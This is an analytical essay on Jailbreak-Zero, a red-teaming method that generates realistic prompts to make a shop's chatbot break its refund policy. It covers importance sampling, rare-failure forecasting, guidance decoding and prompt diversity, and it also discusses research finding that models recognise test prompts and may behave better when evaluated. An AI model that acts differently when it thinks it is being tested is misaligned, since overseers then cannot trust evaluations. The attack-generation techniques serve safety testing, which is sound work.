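where ε is the largest change allowed. If the shop starts from "My kettle arrived broken, what can I do?", a small ε keeps the test close to that complaint. Nöther and colleagues argue that this makes it more likely that an ordinary user could run into the same failure.

The DART paper measures closeness to a reference prompt by cosine similarity. It also reports a manual check of 100 toxic replies per method to see whether each still related to the reference prompt. When prompts were allowed to differ more from the reference, DART found more harmful replies but kept the original intent less often. Prompted attack models had trouble staying close to the reference. With Vicuna 7B as the target, average similarity was 0.69 when the attack model was only instructed to make small changes, and 0.40 when it also saw examples that had worked.

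Most of DART's prompts contain small errors, such as typos or unrelated words. These can raise perplexity sharply while barely changing the embedding, so the same prompt can score as unrealistic on perplexity but realistic on embedding distance. Real users make typos too, so it isn't obvious which measure is more accurate. Closeness to a reference prompt also guarantees realism only if the reference came from a real user. For benign use, Nöther and colleagues took their references from tasks generated with GPT-4, so a prompt could stay very close to its reference without resembling anything a person had typed.

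### Comparing whole sets, and asking people

A thousand copies of one realistic message can score well on both perplexity and closeness to a reference prompt. Measures that compare whole sets of prompts detect this repetition. MAUVE, for example, clusters the embeddings of human and machine-written texts and compares how each set is spread across the clusters. Another approach measures precision (the share of generated prompts that have a real prompt nearby) and recall (the share of real prompts that have a generated one nearby) separately. The thousand copies would have a precision of 100% and a recall close to zero. The density-weighted coverage that Lu and colleagues use is a weighted form of recall.

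A suitable reference set matters even more for these measures than for perplexity. Most chatbot messages have nothing to do with any safety policy, so even a good set of safety tests would have low recall against the whole of ShareGPT. The shop would have to compare its tests with real messages about returns and refunds.

People can also judge realism directly. The shop could mix generated messages with real ones and ask its support staff to pick out the real ones. If they did no better than chance, the wording would be realistic enough for most purposes. Hu and colleagues had reviewers judge whether replies were harmful, not whether the prompts were realistic. They call their prompts "human readable", meaning only that a person can understand them.

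### From test prompts to a failure rate

To see whether realistic prompts can yield the failure rate in live use, let D(x) be the probability that a user sends message x, and f(x) the probability that the target's reply to it breaks the policy. The true failure rate is the average over users' messages:

F = Σₓ D(x) f(x).

An attack model draws its prompts from a different distribution, q, so a test with one reply per prompt estimates Σₓ q(x) f(x). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a standard correction called importance sampling, which gives each generated prompt a weight of D(x)/q(x):

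F = Σₓ q(x) × (D(x)/q(x)) × f(x).

The two q's cancel, so this equals the true rate, provided the attack model has some chance of writing every message that can cause a failure.

Suppose the shop receives two types of message. In type A, a customer presses the assistant for a promise, and in type B, a customer asks a routine question about returns.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that break the policy | 50% | 1% |
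| Share of test prompts | 40% | 60% |
| Share of real traffic | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Weight, D/q | 0.0025 | 1.665 |

The test gives a failure rate of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 1%, or 20.6%. In live use, the rate is 0.001 × 50% + 0.999 × 1%, or 1.049%. Type A causes 97% of the failures in the test but only about 5% in live use. If the shop fixed type A completely, the failure rate would fall to 0.6% in the test but only to 0.999% in live use.

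Realistic wording doesn't correct this. Even if the attack model phrased every type A message exactly as a customer would, the test would still give 20.6%, because 40% of its prompts would still be type A. Realistic wording can, however, improve the estimate for each type. If real customers press for promises less skilfully than the attack model does, the true rate for type A may be well below 50%.

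If only the successful prompts are kept, nobody can work out what share of all the prompts caused a failure. Hu and colleagues' average ASR avoids this by counting every proposed prompt, but it weights all policies equally, although users surely ask for some kinds of forbidden content far more often than others. The five-out-of-five rule distorts the figure further, because it replaces f(x) with something like f(x)⁵.

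Computing the weights from Jailbreak-Zero's components is possible in principle but difficult. The user-prompt model estimates D(x), and q(x) would come from the attack model's probabilities. But the attack model writes out reasoning before each prompt, so computing q(x) would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have led to x. Small errors would also multiply across tokens, so overestimating the ratio by 10% for every token would make the weight of a 100-token prompt too high by a factor of nearly 14,000.

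It would be more practical for the shop to classify a sample of past messages by type, test each type with realistic prompts, and weight the results by each type's share of traffic. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, suggests using field testing alongside red teaming to see whether weaknesses show up in regular use. That would check both the weights and the wording of the prompts.

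### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. They estimate that measuring a probability of around one in 100,000 by plain sampling may take about a million replies.

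Their own method estimates the failure probability for one fixed prompt. It generates many replies in parallel, periodically copies unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the copies' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples replies from versions of the target deliberately made less safe, then reweights them to match the original. Both methods can measure f(x) for a prompt that almost never causes a failure, but neither measures D(x).

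Wu and Hilton study the other part of the problem, where the rare event depends on which input arrives. They used very small models, of one to four layers, and eight artificial input distributions that they could write down exactly, which nobody can do for a shop's customers. They took about 4.3 billion samples for each model and distribution to establish the events' true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the events even once. Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later pointed to a possible bias in one of the extrapolation methods, which treats uncorrelated quantities as independent.

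*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a developer needs, because it uses a small test to predict the worst results of a larger one. For each query, it estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow regularly with the number of queries, so they can be forecast for a larger test. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n.

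Suppose one customer message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing a refund promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. These thresholds are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in rarity. If this continues, one message in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least about a 13% chance. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest scores in the test, which makes the forecast sensitive to chance. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

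These forecasts assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and in their misuse experiments a language model wrote both sets of queries. The shop could use their method to forecast what would happen if it sent a hundred times as many prompts from the same attack model, but to predict what customers will do, it would need a sample of their messages, such as past conversations or a small trial. Jones and colleagues also warn that a search optimised to find failures can find cases too rare to matter in practice. This could easily be true of a prompt that Jailbreak-Zero picks out of 20,000 proposals.

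### When the target recognises a test

Unrealistic prompts may also change how the target behaves. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, and found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on six models, and the best probe for each model separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

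These probe results show that models carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but they could do so without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats the effect on safety behaviour as a separate question from detection. It also examines whether models are aware of a test or just respond to its format. If they respond to format, natural wording may not be enough to hide a test, because its other features could still reveal it.

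A probe on the target model's activations could itself serve as a measure of fidelity. Perplexity under GPT-2 measures how predictable a prompt is to GPT-2, whereas a probe would show whether the target represents the prompt differently from a customer's message. The shop would need access to the target's activations, which commercial providers rarely give.

Too many type A messages make the measured failure rate too high, but if the target behaves better when it detects a test, that makes the rate too low. The shop therefore can't assume that 20.6% is even an upper limit on failures in live use.

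## How does classifier-free guidance make prompts more like those of real users?

In Jailbreak-Zero, classifier-free guidance makes each token's probability depend partly on the user-prompt model, the small model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The term comes from image generation, where it refers to a different formula with quite different effects.

### From images to text

Diffusion models create an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. An earlier method, classifier guidance, made the image match a requested class (a breed of dog, say) more closely. It used a separately trained image classifier and adjusted every step in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got a similar effect without the classifier. They trained one network to predict the noise both with the class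 label and without it, by dropping the label from a random share of the training examples. At each step they combined the two predictions:

(1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z).

Here z is the unfinished image, c is the label, ε(z, c) and ε(z) are the noise predictions with and without the label, and w is the guidance strength. If w is zero, the label has its normal influence. If w is positive, the result moves past the labelled prediction, away from the unlabelled one, which *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes as extrapolating beyond the positive prediction. Image quality improves, but the images vary less.

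Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method to language models. These need no special training for it, because they can continue a text whether or not a prompt comes before it. Let c be the prompt and w a possible continuation. The aim is to favour continuations that fit the prompt so well that a reader could guess the prompt from them:

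P̂(w|c) ∝ P(w) × P(c|w)^γ.

P(w) is the probability of the continuation without the prompt, P(c|w) is the probability of the prompt given the continuation, and γ sets how much the second factor counts. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one. By Bayes' rule, P(c|w) equals P(w|c) × P(c) / P(w). P(c) is the same for every continuation, so it disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

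P̂(w|c) ∝ P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1).

Taking logarithms gives the form that a program applies at each token, up to a constant:

log P̂ = log P(w) + γ [log P(w|c) − log P(w)].

At γ = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at γ = 1 it behaves normally. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the prompt asks for a message about a kettle, and the model gives the words "kettle" and "thanks" a probability of 0.2 each. Without the prompt, "thanks" would still have a probability of 0.2, but "kettle" would have only 0.05. At γ = 1.5, "kettle" becomes twice as likely as "thanks".

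This exaggeration usually narrows the choice of next token. Sanchez and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and found a mean of 4.7 with guidance and 5.4 without. Guidance also changed the ranking of the tokens somewhat, so it did more than favour the tokens that were already most likely.

The narrowing can lower the chance of finding at least one success in many samples. In a coding test with CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, γ = 1.1 raised the share of problems solved in one try from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 100 tries from 22.0% to 20.1%. At γ = 2, both shares fell, to 8.6% and 17.6%. Many problems that the model had a small chance of solving without guidance were never solved with it. Jailbreak-Zero depends on small chances like these because it samples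 thousands of proposals to find some that work.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that classifier-free guidance is not widely adopted for running large language models. However, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, list it among the measures that considerably improve how well models follow a developer's standing instructions.

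### Negative prompts

The starting point of the formula doesn't have to be the model without a prompt. A user can put in any text whose influence they want to remove, and this text is called a negative prompt. With c̄ as the negative prompt, the rule becomes

log P̂ = log P(w|c̄) + γ [log P(w|c) − log P(w|c̄)].

People who generate images often use phrases such as "bad quality" as the negative prompt c̄. Sanchez and colleagues tried the idea on a chatbot, with its default instruction as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive prompt. The subtraction cancels what the two instructions have in common and leaves the effect of asking for sadness. A blind comparison collected 611 votes from 71 people. At the best setting, γ = 3, voters judged that the guided answer followed the edited instruction better 75% of the time, and the answers were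 no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to fall at γ = 4.

A red teamer could use negative prompts to make test messages more natural without any user data. The shop could prompt its attack model for a message "as a hurried customer would type it", and use a request for a polished letter of complaint as the negative prompt. Unlike Jailbreak-Zero's guidance, this would need no second model. But it would rely on what the attack model has learned about how customers write, which may be a stereotype.

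### The rule in Jailbreak-Zero

Hu and colleagues draw each token from

(1 − α) × p_attack(xₖ₊₁ | x₁:ₖ) + α × π_D(xₖ₊₁ | x₁:ₖ),

where p_attack is the attack model's distribution, π_D is the user-prompt model's, and α is the guidance weight. This is a weighted average of the probabilities from two different models. The standard method subtracts logarithms, normally from the same model with and without a prompt. Hu and colleagues cite neither Ho and Salimans nor Sanchez and colleagues, and they don't explain why they use the same name for a different rule.

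Suppose the attack model has written "My kettle arrived broken, so please" and only three words can come next. The attack model gives the highest probability to "confirm", which would push the assistant to make a promise, while the user-prompt model gives the highest probability to "help". The last column gives the perplexity a long text would have under the user-prompt model if every step were like this one.

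| Rule | "confirm" | "refund" | "help" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack model alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.9 |
| User-prompt model alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Average, α = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| Geometric average, α = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5.9 |
| Extrapolation away from the user-prompt model, γ = 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 8.8 |

For "confirm", the average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. The extrapolation uses the attack model for P(w|c) and the user-prompt model for P(w), which gives 0.70^1.5 / 0.10^0.5 for "confirm" before rescaling. This makes "confirm" more likely and "help" almost impossible, so the message sounds less like a customer's, when the tester wants it to sound more like one.

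Swapping the two models doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 1.5, the swapped formula would give "confirm" a probability of about 0.02 and "help" about 0.85, which overshoots the ordinary customer's probabilities and leaves little of the test. The standard formula does what the tester wants only when γ is between 0 and 1, because it then interpolates between the models instead of extrapolating. With the models swapped and γ = 0.2, it becomes the geometric average in the table, which is the closest the standard method comes to Jailbreak-Zero's rule.

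A geometric average multiplies probabilities, so a word that is very unlikely under either model stays unlikely. An ordinary average adds them, so each word keeps at least α times its probability under the user-prompt model, even if its probability under the attack model is zero. If the attack model had given "help" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the ordinary average would still give it about 0.12, while the geometric average would give it less than 0.001.

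Adding probabilities also limits how much unnatural wording the rule can remove. At α = 0.2, every word keeps at least 80% of the probability the attack model gave it, even a stilted word that no customer would use. So at small values of α, Hu and colleagues' rule can change perplexity only modestly. In the example, perplexity falls from 6.9 to 5.6, although the user-prompt model on its own would write text with a perplexity of 2.5.

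Averaging avoids the narrowing that Sanchez and colleagues found. The entropy of an average is never lower than the weighted average of the two models' entropies, and in the example it is higher than either. Any loss of variety must therefore have another cause, such as the high probability the user-prompt model gives to common phrases or the smaller number of prompts that succeed.

### Why fewer prompts succeed

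Drawing each token from the average is the same as drawing it from the user-prompt model with probability α and from the attack model otherwise. In a 60-token message at α = 0.2, about 12 tokens come from the user-prompt model. The chance that none do is about one in 650,000, so practically every message contains some. The example prompts that Hu and colleagues print are mostly much longer, so they would contain more tokens from the user-prompt model.

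Not all of these 12 tokens change the message. After "I'd like to get my money", for example, both models will give "back" a high probability. Even in the kettle example, where their predictions differ greatly, a draw from the user-prompt model has to change the word only about 60% of the time. If every step were like that, about seven of the 60 tokens would differ from what the attack model would have generated.

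Each change can take the message off course, because the user-prompt model learned how people write to a general assistant, not how to test a refund policy. The assistant can respond to "My kettle arrived broken, so please help" by explaining the returns procedure, which breaks no rule. But the attack model continues from the new word and can add "me by confirming that I'll get my money back". An occasional stray word does less damage this way than if the attack model had to follow a fixed plan. Hu and colleagues still report that the average attack success rate fell from 21.1% of proposals to 12.6% at α = 0.2.

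The timing of the guidance might matter as much as its strength. *Muse* (2023), which describes a model that generates images from tokens, reports that guidance increases fidelity but reduces diversity. The Muse team preserved more diversity by starting with little or no guidance and raising it steadily, which left the early tokens less constrained. A red teamer could raise α in the same way. The attack model would then determine the topic and approach in the opening words, and the user-prompt model would influence the phrasing of the rest. Hu and colleagues keep α constant within each experiment, so their results don't show whether raising it gradually would preserve more successes.

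### Details that the paper leaves open

The attack model writes out its reasoning before each test message, and a fixed label separates the two. In the one full output that Hu and colleagues print, the reasoning is longer than the message. They don't say whether they apply guidance to the reasoning.

If guidance also applies to the plan, a model trained on users' messages chooses a tenth or a fifth of the words in a plan that no user would write. At α = 0.2, that is about 50 tokens of a 250-token plan. The plan could become incoherent, or the output might never reach the label that marks the start of the message. Part of the fall in success would then come from muddled planning, and a tester could avoid that part by switching guidance on only after the label. If guidance already starts there, the fall in success comes only from the message's wording.

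They also don't say what input the user-prompt model is given. The formula shows both models continuing the same text, x₁:ₖ, but the attack model's input must also include the policy. If the user-prompt model is given only the message so far, it has no access to the policy. If it is given the whole instruction, its input is very different from the messages it was fine-tuned on, and its predictions may be poor.

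The order of operations in the sampler could matter too. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before they draw one. If the program averages first, a token with a probability of 0.05 under the user-prompt model and almost none under the attack model has an average of 0.01, and the program may then discard it. If the program discards tokens from each model separately before averaging, the same token may survive. Hu and colleagues say that they used default settings for sampling, which doesn't settle the order. Their paper links to a code repository, where readers can check all three points.

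### What a tester needs to run it

Both models must use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens. Hu and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that otherwise the models' lists of probabilities have different lengths and can't be added. For instance, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. Even equal lengths wouldn't be enough, since token 500 might be "refund" in one list and "the" in the other.

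The shop would therefore have to choose its two models together. Hu and colleagues could pair Gemma 3 27B with Gemma 3 270M because both belong to the same family. A tester who prefers an attack model from a family with no small model would have to fine-tune a larger one, and fine-tune again whenever they switch to an attack model with a different tokenizer.

The tester also needs the attack model's full list of probabilities at every step. These are easy to get from open models that run on the tester's own machines. Commercial services typically return only the finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens, which isn't enough to compute the average.

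A model with 270 million parameters adds only about 1% to the computation of one with 27 billion, although the two have to run together, token by token. Standard classifier-free guidance adds far more because it runs the same network twice for each token. Sanchez and colleagues argue that the doubling can still be worthwhile. They found no significant difference between a guided model and an unguided one of twice the size on five of nine benchmark tasks, and each did better on two of the other four.

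### Filtering instead of steering

A tester could also leave the sampling alone and discard the least natural prompts afterwards. Hu and colleagues mention this option and say that it can be inefficient, but they give no figures. (They describe it as filtering out prompts with low perplexity, which must be a slip for high perplexity, because low perplexity is what their fidelity score rewards.)

The paper's results suggest that filtering might do rather well. Guidance at α = 0.2 reduced the number of successful prompts by about 40% and raised fidelity by about 5%, from 0.475 to 0.498. If the tester instead discarded the 40% of the basic method's successful prompts with the highest perplexity, about as many would be left, and their typical perplexity would fall by more than 5% unless all the prompts were almost equally predictable. If perplexities follow a lognormal distribution, which is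 a reasonable guess, a spread of only about 7% around the middle would be enough to produce a 5% fall, and the perplexities of real texts usually vary far more than that.

Filtering also has fewer requirements. It works with any tokenizer and any attack model, including one behind a commercial service, because the scoring model needs only the finished text. Discarding the most stilted proposals before testing would also save computation, because scoring a message with a small model takes much less computation than having an 8-billion-parameter target answer it five times.

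Guidance should do better than filtering when natural prompts are very rare among the attack model's proposals, because a filter can only select from what the model proposes. In the kettle example, guidance made "help" 3.2 times as likely. If a natural message needed ten such word choices, guidance would make it about 113,000 times as likely, while 20,000 proposals made without guidance might not include one. Which method is better therefore depends on how far the attack model's usual style is from the users'. The comparison would be easy to run, since the basic method's prompts already exist and only need scoring.

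A filter can also remove variety. Messages about unusual products tend to have high perplexity because they contain rare words, so a strict cut-off would remove them along with the badly written ones. The shop could reduce this problem by ranking messages within each topic.

### Steering and scoring with the same data

Hu and colleagues use the same symbol, π_D, for the model that steers the prompts and the model that computes fidelity, and they define D as ShareGPT. Steering is therefore almost guaranteed to improve the fidelity score, because one model trained on ShareGPT pushes the prompts towards ShareGPT's wording and another trained on ShareGPT is used to measure whether they have moved closer to it.

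Ho and Salimans raised a similar worry about classifier guidance, which uses an image classifier to steer generation. Researchers also used image classifiers to score the quality of the resulting images, so the method might have scored well simply because its images fooled classifiers. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier from the method partly to test this. They still got a similar trade-off between quality and diversity, which suggests that fooling classifiers was not the whole explanation.

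Hu and colleagues partly answer the objection by steering with Gemma 3 270M and scoring the finished text with GPT-2. The two networks have different designs and tokenizers, so they are unlikely to share all their quirks. A phrase that Gemma overrates for no good reason should gain little under GPT-2. The separation was necessary anyway, because GPT-2's different tokenizer prevents it from steering a Gemma model.

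But using separate models doesn't correct for bias in ShareGPT, because both will have learned it. For the shop, a higher score might only mean that the test messages have become more like those of ChatGPT users.

The test would be fairer if the shop steered with messages from one group of customers and scored with messages from another. That would show whether the steering model had only memorised particular phrases. To test for bias in the collection itself, the shop would have to score with messages from another source, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Hu and colleagues report neither test. Their gain of about 5% is small for such a favourable test, which fits the earlier point that averaging can remove only a little of the attack model's own wording.

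### Related ways of combining models

Averaging is one of several ways to combine next-token probabilities, and some of the others might suit this task better.

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to suppress faults, such as repetition, that are worse in small models. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues listed it in their introduction among the techniques behind Jailbreak-Zero, but they never describe it in their account of the method, and the version published in July no longer lists it. If the small model were the user-prompt model, contrastive decoding would shift prompts in the same direction as the extrapolation in the table, making them less like users' messages.

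Subtraction can promote nonsense. Suppose the large model gives "llama" a probability of one in 10,000 and the small model gives it one in ten million. The ratio is 1,000, compared with only 7 for "confirm". Contrastive decoding therefore includes a plausibility threshold, which rules out any token whose probability under the large model is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's. In the kettle example, the cut-off would be 0.07. That removes "llama", but also "help", the word customers like best, because the attack model gives it a probability of only 0.05.

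Adding such a threshold to Jailbreak-Zero's average would have the same mixed effect. It would block words that make no sense in the test, so more prompts would probably succeed. But it would also block the user-like words that the attack model rarely produces. A lower threshold, such as a fiftieth of the top probability, would keep "help" and still exclude "llama".

DExperts, a method from 2021 for steering a model away from toxic language, uses two small models beside the main one. An "expert" has learned from text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" from text without it, and the method multiplies the main model's probabilities by the ratio between them. For red teaming, the expert could be the user-prompt model π_D, and the anti-expert could be the same small model before its fine-tuning, π₀:

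P̂ ∝ p_attack × (π_D / π₀)^λ,

where λ sets the strength. The ratio isolates what the fine-tuning on users' messages has changed, so habits that the small model had from the start cancel out. Suppose π₀ gives the three words in the kettle example probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The untuned model already liked "help" as much as the tuned one does, so that preference tells us nothing about users. With λ = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.45 for "confirm", 0.48 for "refund" and 0.06 for "help". The gain goes to "refund", the only word that fine-tuning made more likely.

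This is closer to classifier-free guidance in the original sense, because it exaggerates the difference that one change makes. It should also lose fewer successes than averaging, since the attack model's probabilities still multiply every token's score and the small model can't insert words that don't fit the task. All three models would need to share a tokenizer, and one more small model would have to run. A large λ would bring back the nonsense problem, so a mild threshold would be sensible.

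None of the rules so far stops the attack model from writing a thousand messages about kettles. CorrSynth, a 2024 method for generating varied synthetic datasets, addresses this by writing several texts in parallel and steering each one away from the others at every token. If one of the shop's test messages begins to discuss a kettle, words about kettles become less likely in the others. Each message's wording may be less random because the method extrapolates, but the set as a whole should cover more subjects.

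CorrSynth's contrast could raise diversity and the DExperts ratio could raise fidelity, so combining them is the most promising way to improve both. The combination would multiply the attack model's probabilities by π_D / π₀ and divide them by the probabilities conditioned on the neighbouring messages, with a separate strength for each adjustment. The two parts could conflict, because a message pushed towards an unusual topic will tend to have less common wording and therefore a higher perplexity. Hu and colleagues tested neither part. A tester could also get the contrast from a negative prompt, using a prompt for the policy in general as c and one for the policy applied to broken kettles as c̄. That would require two passes through the large attack model for every token, whereas telling the model in words to pick another topic requires only one.

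## How does showing earlier prompts lead to new ones?

A model given the same instruction thousands of times keeps producing the same few ideas. Seen-example reference (SER) is meant to correct this by asking the attack model to move on from a topic that has already worked.

### Why independent samples repeat themselves

Sampling a model many times varies the wording of its answers more than their content. For *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which car was the best to get in 2023. The five answers they print differ in wording but all recommend the same Toyota. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten tries.

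They attribute the repetition partly to training, which pushes a model towards one highly rated answer for each prompt. Larger models also tended to repeat themselves more. Gemma 2 gave 5.66 distinct answers in ten at 2 billion parameters but 3.03 at 27 billion, the size of Jailbreak-Zero's attack model.

Drawing each message independently can't correct this, because the ten-thousandth message is as likely to be about a kettle as the first. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) asked a Gemma model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Uniformly random guesses would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries.

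Sampling more randomly makes a model's answers more varied, but not varied enough. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked six models from around 2023 to list three influential people of the nineteenth century, ten times each. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely when raised. On average, each model's 30 answers contained 4.3 different names at a temperature of 0.3 and 7.8 at 1.0. People who replied to the same question on the social network X gave 25 different names in 28 answers.

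### The procedure

Hu and colleagues divide the proposals for each policy into two halves, so in a run of 20,000 the steps are:

1. The attack model writes 10,000 proposals from the plain instruction.
2. The target and the judge test these proposals as in the basic method, which leaves a set of successes.
3. For each of the other 10,000 proposals, the program picks one success at random, shows it to the attack model as a reference, and asks for a prompt on a different topic.
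4. The target and the judge test the second half in the same way as the first.

If the reference is "Can you promise a refund for my late parcel", the attack model might write about a gift card instead. It can keep the reference's approach because it is asked only for a different topic. This could help the new prompt succeed, but it could also leave the second half with many topics and few approaches.

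The first half supplies about 2,100 references at the basic method's average success rate of 21.1%, and each appears about five times in the second half. At a success rate of 1%, the first half supplies only 100 references, and each appears about 100 times. The run must pause once, between the halves, but the attack model can write all the proposals within each half in parallel.

### A worked example with five topics

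Suppose the attack model writes about five topics, with the shares in the second column below, and prompts on every topic succeed equally often. It always follows the instruction to change topic, and keeps the remaining topics in the same proportions to one another. If the reference is about a late parcel, the other four topics divide parcels' 20%, and the share of prompts about kettles rises from 50% to 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. If the reference is about a kettle, the share about kettles is zero.

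Averaging over all possible references gives topic j a share of

qⱼ = pⱼ × Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ),

where p is a topic's share under plain sampling and the sum covers every topic i except j.

| Topic | Plain sampling | Second half with SER | Whole run with SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettles | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Late parcels | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Unworn coats | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| Gift cards | 10% | 15% | 12% |
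| Duplicate orders | 5% | 8% | 6% |

SER spreads the prompts more evenly over these five topics but doesn't add a sixth. It also does little for very rare topics, because no topic's share in this example can grow by more than a factor of about 1.6 in the second half. A topic that plain sampling produces once in 100,000 proposals would probably still not appear. SER has the largest effect when one topic dominates. If kettles made up 90% of proposals, rare topics would become about nine times as common in the second half. SER would not change the topics' shares if they were all equally common.

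Further rounds wouldn't even out the topics. If a third batch took its references from the second, the share of prompts about kettles would rise again to about 41%, because fewer of the references would be about kettles. Over many such rounds, the share would settle at 37%.

A real attack model doesn't keep its proportions when shown a reference, and this change could produce new topics. A reference about a late parcel might lead the model to write about parcels left with a neighbour or sent to an old address, which the plain instruction would almost never produce. Because the reference is a message that works, it also contains information that the policy's text doesn't.

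Success rates also differ between topics, and SER steers away from the topics that succeed most often. If 40% of kettle messages succeed but only 10% of messages on the other four topics do, kettles supply 80% of the references. The share of kettle messages then falls to about 12% in the second half, and the overall success rate falls from 25% in the first half to 13.5% in the second. If kettle messages never succeeded, no reference would concern a kettle, and the share of kettle messages would rise from 50% to 59% even though they all fail. Shifts away from successful topics may be one reason why SER lowered the average success rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

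### Experiments with earlier answers in view

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Each model answered 100 questions eight times. In the first condition, the researchers repeated the question. In the second, they paraphrased it each time. In the third, they added a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer. In the fourth, they kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

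Paraphrasing and the standing instruction helped only slightly. When shown the earlier answers, all three models roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers. Those writers were the paper's own authors, all from the same institution, so people in general would probably give more varied answers. The result still suggests that the models could already produce other answers, and that listing specific answers to avoid elicits them better than a general request for novelty.

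*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea in red teaming agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. For each agent and each category of risk, a language model first lists six specific bad outcomes and then writes five test cases for each, 30 in total. For each new test case, it is given the earlier ones for the same outcome and has to choose either a different sequence of tool calls or a different kind of trap in the agent's surroundings. In the shop, one test might lead the assistant to look up an order and then issue a refund, and the next might lead it to read an email first.

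When the model wrote all 30 test cases independently, they contained an average of 15.6 different sequences of tool calls. Listing the outcomes first raised this to 18.3, and also showing earlier test cases raised it to 28.4, close to the maximum of 30. The model was given at most four earlier test cases each time. The counts include test cases in which the agent did not misbehave.

Showing the generator its earlier attempts can also help tests succeed. When an agent refused a test case, Zhou and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite it up to three times. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, independent rewrites succeeded on 34.2% of the refused cases. Showing DeepSeek-R1 its previous rewrites and telling it that they had failed raised this to 37.8%, and adding a record of what the agent had done raised it to 45.6%. SER shows only successful attempts and leaves out the target's replies, so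 it omits information that was useful in this experiment.

### One reference or the whole history

Both experiments show the model every relevant earlier text, whereas SER shows only one. In the five-topic example, five independent prompts cover an average of 2.8 topics. Five from the second half of an SER run cover an average of 3.2, and five written with the full history shown cover all five topics, if the model always follows the instruction. For a sixth prompt, the model has to find a new topic or break the instruction.

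Showing the attack model every earlier proposal is impractical when there are thousands. If a message averages 60 tokens, SER adds about 600,000 input tokens over its 10,000 referenced proposals. Including all earlier messages for each of 20,000 proposals would add about 12 billion. The history would also exceed Gemma 3 27B's input limit of about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 2,100 such messages. And the attack model would have to write its proposals one at a time, because each would depend on all the earlier ones.

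The shop could compromise by showing a few references at a time. With three random references in the five-topic example, at least one would be about a kettle seven times out of eight, so kettles could make up at most 12.5% of the second half. The shop could also list topics instead of showing whole messages, since "broken kettle" takes only a few tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues call conditioning on existing answers a resource-intensive heuristic, and they found a way to avoid repeating it for every prompt. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write new answers while showing it up to four earlier ones, then used those answers to train a single new word for Gemma, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With this word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses in the number game became much more varied. A tester would have to train the word only once, but guessing numbers is much simpler than finding new ways to test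 a policy.

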